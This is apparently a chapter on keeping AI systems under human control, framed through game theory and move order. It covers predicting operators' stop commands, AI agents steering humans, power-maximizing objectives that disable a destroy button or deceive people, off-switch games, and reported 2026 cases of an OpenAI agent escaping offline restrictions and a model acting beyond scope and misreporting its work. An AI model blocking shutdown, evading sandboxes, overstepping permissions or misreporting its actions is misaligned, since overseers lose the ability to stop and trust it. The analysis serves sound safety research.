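The robot's advantage depends on reading the human's hand while there is still time to respond. Similarly, if an AI can read a stop command on its way to the machine and still has time to block the channel, the AI moves second, even if the operators see no delay. To prevent this, the operators would have to encrypt the command or make the channel faster than the AI's response.

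### Small advantages from prediction

A program without a camera can still win at rock-paper-scissors if it can predict the player's next throw. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability q, plays the shape that beats its prediction, and is equally likely to tie or lose when it predicts wrongly. It then wins with probability q and loses with probability (1 − q)/2. At q = 0.4, it wins 40 percent of the rounds and loses 30 percent. This advantage would be hard to notice in one round, but after 300 rounds the program has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead.

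The player can remove this advantage by rolling a die for each throw, which brings q down to ⅓. The advantage exists only because people's own choices follow patterns, so how much they lose to prediction depends on how strong those patterns are.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest attempt so far to predict what people do in psychological experiments, a language model called Centaur. The researchers built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. For the main test, they held back data from a tenth of the participants in each experiment. Centaur had to predict each of these participants' choices from the instructions and what that person had done so far.

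Binz and colleagues score a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives two options equal probability scores 0.69. Averaged over all choices, Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

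These scores aren't accuracies, and the experiments offer different numbers of options, so we can't read off how often Centaur is right. But for a task with two options we can work out a range, if we assume that the model is well calibrated, which means that it is right 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent sure. An example is the "two-step task", in which people learn which of two options leads to treasure. Centaur scored 0.51 on a version with a cover story that it hadn't seen in training. There are two extreme ways to get this score:

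- The model is certain about some choices and guesses the rest. Certainty scores 0 and guessing 0.69, so it must be guessing about 74 percent of the time. Half of these guesses are wrong, which gives an accuracy of 63 percent.
- The model is equally sure of every prediction. A score of 0.51 then corresponds to an accuracy of 79 percent.

We can now translate this into the stop-channel example. If an AI predicted the operators' channel as well as these models predict the two-step task, and blocked the predicted channel, the remaining commands would get through:

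| Predictor | Score | Accuracy, if calibrated | Commands that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| Llama | 0.63 | 55–68% | 32–45% |
| Specialised model | 0.61 | 56–70% | 30–44% |
| Centaur | 0.51 | 63–79% | 21–37% |

Binz and colleagues do report an accuracy for one other task, predicting how people would act in four economic games, where Centaur was right 64 percent of the time. At that rate, 36 percent of the commands would get through.

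This way, the operators lose part of the 50 percent chance that a secret coin toss would have given them, but they don't lose any guarantee. The scores also don't measure how predictable people are when they try not to be. Participants in the two-step task want treasure and have no reason to hide their choices, while operators who know that an AI is trying to predict them might behave less regularly. On the other hand, Llama 3.1 is an old model, and a predictor built on a newer one might do better.

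### What Centaur's critics found

A model can predict single choices well without being able to produce a realistic sequence of them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one of two options pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, until the two switch after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice is right in most rounds. If it played the task itself, it would stay with the first option forever, whereas people notice the switch and adapt.

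Centaur showed some of the same weakness. It predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted to the switch less clearly, and in some runs not at all. The choices it had to predict came from a simulated learner, so this task doesn't measure how well it predicts people. In a second task, which used human data, Centaur predicted about as well as a specialised model. People explore more in that task when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur didn't when it played alone. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explores much as people do in the same task and earns a similar average reward (54.1 points against 52.8 for people). The two groups looked at different statistics, and their results are hard to reconcile.

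This criticism matters little for an AI that only has to block the next command, because it can see the earlier commands and needs to predict just one more. It matters more for an AI that has to prepare its blocks two days ahead, because that AI has to continue a sequence on its own.

Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, in which people have to work out an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes. The specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues, however, had found that Centaur predicted well on several other tasks outside its training data, including a three-option bandit task and a set of logic problems. Deciding whether to trigger an emergency stop is unlike any of these tasks, and operators rarely make that decision, so an AI would have little data to learn from. It is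 hard to say whether Centaur's accuracy would carry over.

Other critics have asked whether Centaur explains anything about the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the planning that some people use in the two-step task, even though it reproduces the mix of planners and non-planners. These objections may well be right, but they don't protect the operators, because an AI can block the channel they choose without knowing why they chose it.

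### A machine that adapts while people play

In all the cases so far, the machine's objective is to make people lose. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied games in which the interests of human and machine were neither aligned nor opposed. Participants moved a mouse or a finger on a touchscreen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height showed their current cost, which also depended on an action of the machine that they couldn't see. The machine had its own cost to minimise and had access to the human's action.

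There were three experiments with 20 different people in each. The participants' task stayed the same, and only the machine's way of adapting changed.

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting its action in the direction that lowered its own cost. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven adjustment speeds. People's choices settled near the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed, but at the fastest they settled near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader, which was better for the human.

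A simplified version shows why. Let h be the human's action and m the machine's. The machine's cost in the experiment was ½m² − hm + h², which equals ½(m − h)² + ½h². This cost falls as the machine's action gets closer to the human's and as the human's gets closer to 0. For the human, we make up a simple cost, (h + 1)² + (m − 2)², so she would like her own action to be −1 and the machine's to be 2.

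If the machine doesn't react, the human can't influence its action m, so she chooses −1. The machine's best reply is also −1, so neither side gains by changing its action. If the machine instead copies her at once, her choice also sets m. She then does best at ½, a compromise between the action she wants for herself and the one she wants for the machine.

| Machine's rule | Human's best action | Machine's action | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
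|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at −1 | −1 | −1 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Copy the human | ½ | ½ | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Move half as far as the human | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The human does better when the machine reacts quickly, for the same reason that the operators in the machine-time example do better when the AI sees what they have granted. Nobody told the participants that they were leading, but they found the leader's choice by moving the cursor and watching the bar.

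### How the machine can take the lead back

In the third experiment (the bottom row of the table), the machine still responded to the human's action, but it followed a rule of the form "move L times as far as the human" and adjusted L between trials. It ran two trials with slightly different values of L, compared its own cost in the two, and changed L in the direction that lowered that cost. This required no information about the human's cost.

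In the simplified version, a machine that starts by copying the human (L = 1) would lower L step by step until it reached ½. The human's best reply is then 0, the action that minimizes the machine's cost. Her own cost rises from 4.5 to 5, even though she gives her best reply to every rule the machine uses. In the experiment, people's actions also shifted from the human-led equilibrium towards the machine's optimum, which raised their own costs. By the end, the machine's costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible value. With only 20 people, this doesn't prove that they were equal, and the final values of L still differed from the predicted ones.

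The second experiment gave the opposite result, favouring the human at the machine's expense. The machine estimated how people responded to its rule, chose the best rule given this estimate, and repeated the process as people adapted. This moved the game towards an equilibrium in which each side correctly anticipates how the other reacts. The shift was statistically significant in the rules the two sides followed, but not in their actions.

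In the third experiment, the human moves first in single actions, because the machine's action depends on hers. But the machine moves first in plans, because it settles on a rule and people then find their best reply to it without noticing the rule. Overseers who only check that an AI responds to their actions could therefore miss that it chose its responses to steer them. To catch this, they would have to look at how its rule changes over time.

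Chasnov and colleagues suggest that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about its rules in the same way, though the machine could then go one level higher. They didn't see this happen, but their participants had little chance to try, since they couldn't see the machine's actions and had been told only to keep a bar small.

The machine's method also doesn't change what the human can guarantee, at least in the simplified version. If the machine's action must lie between −2 and 2, the human can keep her cost to at most 16 by choosing −1, and she can't guarantee a lower cost whether she moves first or second. All the results in the table are far better than this guarantee.

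### When more information leads people astray

The same research group later repeated the first experiment online in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They recruited people through the recruitment platform Prolific and tested 30 in each version of the game. Each participant played four 25-second trials at each of five speeds of machine adjustment. Some trials mirrored the controls so that people couldn't simply remember a good position.

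Outcomes were again near the Nash equilibrium with slow machines and near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium with fast ones. People's costs fell as the machine got faster, while the machine's costs stayed about the same. This supports the earlier finding with new participants and two-dimensional actions, but it isn't an independent replication.

Isa and colleagues also tested a second display. The first showed people only their current cost, as the size of a circle. The second showed a grid of dots around the cursor, with lighter colours where the cost was lower. The extra information moved the outcomes back towards the Nash equilibrium instead of helping.

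The likely reason is that the grid showed the cost of each position if the machine's action stayed the same. In the simplified game with a machine that copies the human, her best position is ½, with a cost of 4.5. From there, the grid would show a cost of 4.21 at 0.4, but if she moved to 0.4, the machine would follow and her cost would rise to 4.52. The circle would show her this rise, while the grid would keep showing lower costs in the direction of −1.

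An operator's dashboard could contain the same mistake. If it shows how well each intervention would work against the AI's present behaviour, it leaves out the AI's response. Operators facing an AI that adapts quickly need to see how well each intervention would work after the AI has responded.

### Whoever updates more slowly leads

The experiments suggest that speed can determine the order of moves even when both sides act all the time. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for systems that make decisions about people. "Strategic classification" is the study of what happens when people change their behaviour to get a better result from such a system. For example, loan applicants might sign up for several credit cards because they know this raises their credit score.

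Earlier work assumed that the institution leads by publishing a model and that people follow by adapting to it. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order depends on how often each side updates. Suppose spammers change their emails once a week. If the spam filter stays the same for months, the spammers can adapt to it, so the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours, it soon adapts to each new kind of email. The spammers then lead, and they do best to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted.

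Ride-sharing drivers have done something similar. They sometimes went offline together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then came back. They could lead the algorithm because it was much faster than they were.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium led by the slower side when one side adapts much faster than the other and both learn well enough. In particular, the slower side has to take into account how the faster one will react. Slow spammers who only adapted to last week's filter, for example, would not gain the advantage of leading.

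### Both sides can want the same leader

We might expect each side to want to lead, or each to want to follow, but sometimes they agree. Zrnic and colleagues show this for a platform that predicts an outcome from a feature that people can inflate. Take the simplest case, with one feature that would predict the outcome perfectly if nobody inflated it. Everyone can add up to 2 to the feature. Let μ be the amount they add and θ the weight that the platform gives to the feature. People gain μθ, and the platform's average loss is

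½[(1 − θ)² + μ²θ²]

The first term is the loss from giving the feature too little weight, and the second is the loss from trusting inflated values.

If the platform leads, people add the full 2 whatever positive weight it chooses. The platform expects this and reduces the weight to 0.2. If people lead, they know that when they add μ, the platform will set the weight to 1/(1 + μ²). Adding more than 1 would lower the weight so much that they would be worse off, so they stop at 1.

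| Who leads | Amount added | Weight | People's gain | Platform's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When people move first, both sides are better off and people manipulate less. If they could add at most 1, the order of moves would make no difference.

The example depends on the platform's formula having no constant term. Everyone inflates the feature by the same amount, so with a constant the platform could subtract the inflation, and it would no longer matter who leads. But Zrnic and colleagues also study a classification problem where only people who would otherwise get a negative label inflate their features, and prove that neither side does worse when people lead. A constant couldn't fully undo this selective inflation. In their simulations of this problem, both sides did clearly better with people leading in some cases,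 and in others the order made no difference. The people in these simulations were learning algorithms, so we don't know whether real users would find the leader's strategy.

Only the side that can update faster can choose the order of moves, because it can also slow down. Zrnic and colleagues have in mind online platforms, which have more data and computing power than their users. An AI that learns faster than its overseers would be in the same position. It could react to each new rule as soon as they introduce it, or keep its behaviour fixed until they have adapted to it.

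When interests are opposed, moving second is never worse than moving first, so a fast AI would choose to move second. If the overseers review their stop procedure once a year and the AI can adapt its blocks every day, it can always respond to the current procedure. Updating more often helps the overseers only if they become faster than the AI, or if each update contains a choice that the AI can't observe or predict before it matters.

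### A simulated human and a faster learner

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, take the difference in speed to its extreme. They simulate two agents in a maze, one standing for a human and one for a powerful AI. The AI agent learns so much faster that the human agent doesn't change at all while it learns. The training has two stages:

1. The human agent learns the best policy for its goal while the AI agent moves at random. At this stage, the AI is just part of the environment.
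2. The human agent's policy is then frozen, and the AI agent learns the best policy for its own goal against it.

The human agent's policy is a kind of contingent plan, because it can react to where the AI agent is. But it was made for a world in which the AI has no goal, so the human agent is worse off than an ordinary Stackelberg leader, who knows that someone will respond and chooses accordingly.

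Harris and simonsdsuo repeat this for many randomly drawn pairs of goals. They then measure each agent's "POWER" at each of the 961 combinations of positions in the 31-cell maze. POWER is roughly the future reward an agent can expect from there, averaged over all the goals. In the runs described here, the two agents' goals are statistically independent, so neither agent is set up to help or harm the other.

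Even so, positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. The table gives the correlation between their POWER values, where −1 would mean that one agent's gain always goes with a proportional loss for the other:

| How far ahead the agents plan | They can pass through each other | They can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

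Blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents, because both preferred to keep out of each other's way, but worse for far-sighted agents. The AI agent's POWER was highest when the human agent was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to trap it there. This advantage appeared rather suddenly as Harris and simonsdsuo made the agents more far-sighted. When the two agents had identical goals, their POWER values were perfectly aligned.

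Harris describes the results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, not as a systematic study. In early tests, the human agent was easier to exploit later if the AI agent had followed a fixed pattern in the first stage instead of moving at random.

POWER doesn't measure guarantees either, because it averages over goals the AI agent might have. The human agent could have high POWER in a position where a hostile AI could trap it. Since the human agent always learns first, we also can't tell from the correlations how much of the conflict comes from the order of learning and how much from sharing a narrow maze. To separate the two, one could let the human agent learn again after the AI agent has settled on its policy, and compare the results.

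## How can an AI be made to commit first, so that humans reply?

Humans gain from moving second only if the AI can't change its move after they reply. One way to achieve this is to give the AI an objective that rewards commitments. Researchers have worked out what such an objective might look like, but have tested it only in a toy world. Another way is to take actions away from the AI, so that it has fewer moves left when the humans choose. People still have to rely mainly on this method with the AI systems of 2026.

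### A measure of power that rewards commitments

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI whose only objective is to preserve and increase human power. A person's power is roughly the number of goals she could achieve if she wanted to. The AI, which they call a robot, doesn't try to find out which of these goals she actually has.

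For one person and one decision, the robot computes her power in four steps:

1. It takes a goal g, which is a set of outcomes she might want. For each of her actions c, it finds the worst action b that its own earlier commitments still allow. The value of c is the probability of reaching g in that case: Q(c) = min over b in A of P(g | c, b), where A is the set of robot actions still allowed.
2. It predicts what she will do if her goal is g. She mostly picks actions with a high Q, but she also has habits and makes mistakes.
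3. It calculates the probability V that she reaches g if she acts as predicted and the robot follows the policy it actually plans to follow.
4. It squares V, adds up the squares for all goals, and takes the logarithm to base 2. The result is her power in bits.

The exponent in the last step gives reliable options more weight. It can be any number above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 as a natural choice. With an exponent of 2, a person who can choose between two certain results has 1 bit of power, while a person whose two goals each have a probability of ½ whatever she does has −1 bit.

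When there are several people, the robot gives extra weight to those with little power. With the recommended settings, if it takes away someone's last choice between two options, no amount of power given to another person who already has such a choice can make up for the loss.

Commitments affect the first step, because a binding commitment makes A smaller. The minimum over a smaller set can't be lower, so Q can only rise or stay the same. Heitzig and Potham use the minimum because it gives the robot a reason to commit without having to guess what anyone wants. They don't claim that people expect the worst.

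### The value of a commitment in the stop-channel example

Suppose the goal is a clean stop. The table shows Q for each of the operators' actions:

| Operators' action | Both blocks allowed | AI bound never to block channel 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop channel 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop channel 2 | 0 | 0 |
| P (cut the power) | 0 | 0 |
| Best action | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row gives the max-min value, so the 1 there means the operators are now alpha-effective for a clean stop. Under the original rules, the AI must block one of the channels, so an AI that can never block channel 1 always blocks channel 2. The operators can then also keep the system running by using channel 2, or stop it with damage by cutting the power. So they can force any of the seven non-empty sets of outcomes, as they could if they moved second.

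The 1 in the table is for operators who always choose the best action. In the model, an operator who makes mistakes picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. At β = 3, she uses channel 1 about 91 percent of the time, so her chance of a clean stop after the commitment is about 0.91.

A commitment can also backfire because people make mistakes. Suppose an operator with the same β has one action worth 1 and another worth 0, and gets 0.95 on average. If a commitment raises the worse action from 0 to ½, she picks it more often, and her average falls to 0.91. So although a commitment can't lower the value of any single action in the decision at hand, it can lower the average a fallible person gets from choosing among them.

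### The cautious estimate and the robot's own estimate

The worst case in step 1 is used only to predict what the person will do. Her power depends on V from step 3, which the robot calculates from its actual policy. The two estimates can differ widely.

Suppose the AI plans always to block channel 2, but hasn't committed to this. For a clean stop, all three of the operator's actions have a cautious value of 0, so the model predicts that she picks one at random. She uses channel 1 a third of the time, and V is ⅓. The same is true if she wants the system to keep running. Only cutting the power has a value of 1 for its own goal. If she makes no mistakes otherwise, her power is as follows:

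| | AI plans to block channel 2 | AI is bound to block channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V for a clean stop | ⅓ | 1 |
| V for continued running | ⅓ | 1 |
| V for a stop with damage | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 11/9 | 3 |
| Power | 0.29 bits | 1.58 bits |

The AI blocks the same channel in both columns. The operator has more power in the second because she can rely on the open channel.

A high V isn't a guarantee, though. If the operators always use channel 1 out of habit and the AI plans to block channel 2, V for a clean stop is 1 even though the AI hasn't committed to anything. The cautious value is still 0, because the AI can change its plan.

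Heitzig and Potham illustrate the same gap with a robot that can do task A or task B for a person who has two buttons. If the robot just does task A, she has no choice and her power is 0 bits. If it commits to doing A after button 1 and B after button 2, she can get whichever she wants, and her power is 1 bit. If it has the same plan but doesn't label the buttons, she has to guess, and her power is −1 bit. In the last two cases the robot acts after she does but decides in advance how it will respond to each button, which helps her only if she knows the plan.

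They also prove that, with a single person who makes no mistakes, such a robot does best to commit at the start to the policy it would follow anyway. Their much simpler experiment placed a simulated human behind a locked door in a small grid world. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This supports the idea that an AI can be helpful without knowing a person's goal, but the robot didn't have to make or keep a promise.

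### What changed in the 2026 version

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) still count achievable goals, giving more weight to reliable goals and to people with little power. They now derive most of the formulas from axioms, one of which requires that a person's powers in two unrelated games add up.

The definitions no longer include the worst-case minimum. The AI starts from a given model of how people behave and calculates how likely they are to reach each goal under its own policy, with a discount for delay. Commitments matter because they change what people believe. Heitzig and Potham prove a result like the earlier one for a single, perfectly rational person who thinks the AI might take any action it hasn't ruled out.

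In the stop-channel example, suppose again that the AI plans always to block channel 2. If the operator thinks the AI is equally likely to block either channel, she might use either one, and her chance of a clean stop is ½. A commitment raises that chance to 1 (leaving the discount aside). But if she already thinks the AI will probably block channel 2, she uses channel 1 and succeeds every time, so the commitment adds nothing to the measure.

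This looks like a step back for keeping control of an AI. The 2026 objective gives an AI no reason to bind itself once people have correctly guessed its habits, although habits guarantee people nothing. The newer approach probably describes people better, since few of them always plan for the worst. It also lets developers use whatever model of human behaviour fits the data.

Both versions also predict that the AI will bind itself to wait for confirmation before it carries out an order. If a person gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1 percent, the 2025 version requires two confirmations. The 2026 version requires only one, because it also counts the delay before the first attempt succeeds.

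### When the objective takes the reply away

Both papers report that such an AI may stop people from switching it off. In one example, it has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would end its help to people for good.

The 2026 paper works through a case in which a person has a power of 100 with the AI's help and 90 without it. Unless she is very unlikely to press the destroy button, the AI disables it. It then leaves the pause button on only if it expects her to press it in fewer than about one in eleven steps. People who often want to pause the AI may therefore lose the ability to do so.

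Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as the AI measures it. This is hard to accept for a destroy button, which people want in case the AI's measurements are wrong. They also warn that errors in training could give the AI a convenient but inaccurate model of the world and lead it into "wishful thinking". They suggest making the AI assume a small probability that it will break down or turn against human power, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

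The AI might also give people false beliefs about each other. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If each knows what the other will do, one cooperates and reaches her goal with probability ⅓, while the other doesn't cooperate and is certain to reach his. If each wrongly believes that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and each succeeds with probability ¾. The robot prefers the second result, so it deceives them. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for differences between what people expect each other to do and what they actually do. Without such a penalty, people would have reason to doubt what the AI tells them, including its commitments.

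### The off-switch game

An older model gives an AI a different reason to let humans reply. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, describes a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The robot wants what is best for the human but isn't sure whether the plan is good for her. She knows, and will press the off switch if it isn't.

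Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 2, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, which is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore prefers to wait. In general, with U for the value of the plan,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is what the robot expects from waiting, and the right side is the better of its other two options.

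This reason to wait disappears if the robot is certain about the plan, because it then learns nothing from the human's decision. The reason also weakens if she makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. A robot that is certain the plan is good would rather not wait if there is any chance she will stop it by mistake.

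The game form shows what the human can guarantee:

| Human's action | Robot carries out the plan | Robot switches itself off | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the switch | Plan | Off | Off |
| Don't press it | Plan | Off | Plan |

The human isn't even beta-effective for switching the robot off, because the first column, where the robot acts without waiting for her, contains no "off". If engineers remove that column, so that the robot can't act before her turn, she becomes alpha-effective for "off" whatever the robot believes or wants. The off-switch game explains why a well-meaning robot would wait, but to guarantee that she can switch it off, someone still has to make sure that it can't act first.

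### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters about the plan. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues study a version where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The researchers find that the AI may then act without asking, even if it shares the human's goals and she is perfectly rational.

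A small example shows why. An AI wants to run a job. It knows whether the job is simple or complex, and the operator knows whether the machine has given a warning. All four combinations are equally likely. The job is worth 2 to both of them, except that a complex job during a warning is worth −6.

If the AI always waits, the operator allows the job when there is no warning. When there is a warning, she can't tell whether the job is simple or complex, so she stops it because it is worth −2 on average. The expected value is 1. But if the AI runs simple jobs without asking and waits only with complex ones, she knows that any job she has to decide on is complex. She stops it during a warning and allows it otherwise, and the expected value rises to 1.5.

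In this example, the AI could also wait every time and tell her which kind of job it is, if she can trust the message. Garber and colleagues show that better communication never lowers the value the two can achieve together, but in some games it makes the AI defer to the human less often. So operators can't ensure that they make the final decision just by improving communication with an AI that shares their aims.

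Heitzig and Potham mention a middle way between the two approaches. An AI could start out knowing nothing about a person's goals, form beliefs about them over time, and give the more likely goals more weight when measuring her power.

### What makes a reply usable

Before operators can rely on a beta power, such as their power to get a clean stop, four things have to be true:

- They see which block the AI has committed to.
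- The commitment binds the AI until their reply has taken effect.
- They know which reply works against that block.
- They can carry out this reply in time.

If any of these four conditions fails, an obstructive AI may be able to prevent the clean stop. Suppose the conditions are independent and equally likely to hold, and the AI exploits every failure. Each condition must then hold with a probability above about 84 percent for the operators to do better than with a secret coin toss between the channels, which succeeds half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ ½).

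The third condition came up earlier in the example of the convoy and the mines. The fourth can fail even if monitoring works well. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) was training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI saw what the agent had done, but could reply only after the agent had reached the chatbot.

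The second condition is the hardest to check from outside. An AI may be unable to block channel 1, or it may only have a strong tendency not to. If it leaves the channel open 99 times out of 100, the operators' chance of a clean stop through that channel is 0.99, but their cautious value is 0 because the AI can still block the channel. More training can bring the chance of a clean stop closer to 1 without changing the cautious value.

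### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of authorised scope

People often try to bind AI agents with instructions, such as to work only on certain files or to ask before using an outside service. If the agent were certain to obey, such an instruction would work like a commitment, and users could plan around it.

Before the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models respect such limits, and Astra did worse than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used external tools even when this might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, which affects the first condition too, since users can't reply to an action they don't know about. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that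 it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off between keeping models within scope and having them keep working when a task becomes difficult. This suggests that staying within scope is a tendency that OpenAI tries to strengthen in training and has to balance against others. An instruction to such a model makes some actions less likely, but the model can still take them.

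We shouldn't read too much into one case. The press reports describe the kinds of failure but not how often they happened, and OpenAI ran the tests itself. GPT-6.1 Astra was also worse in this respect than the model before it, so it may not be typical. But other evidence points the same way. Mint reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released this smaller model in October, it claimed only that the model was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope. That improvement helps the average user, but it doesn't rule out any action.

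OpenAI's own decision didn't depend on the model's cooperation. OpenAI moved second, because it observed the model in tests and then chose not to release it. This worked because the model couldn't release itself. It would have worked less well if the model had behaved better in the tests than it would in use, because OpenAI would then have based its decision on misleading results.

OpenAI has since also made some actions unavailable to its models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Unlike an instruction, a missing connection binds a model, as long as the model has no other way to reach the internet. The agent in the September incident was also supposed to be offline, but OpenAI had overlooked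 a gap in its restrictions.
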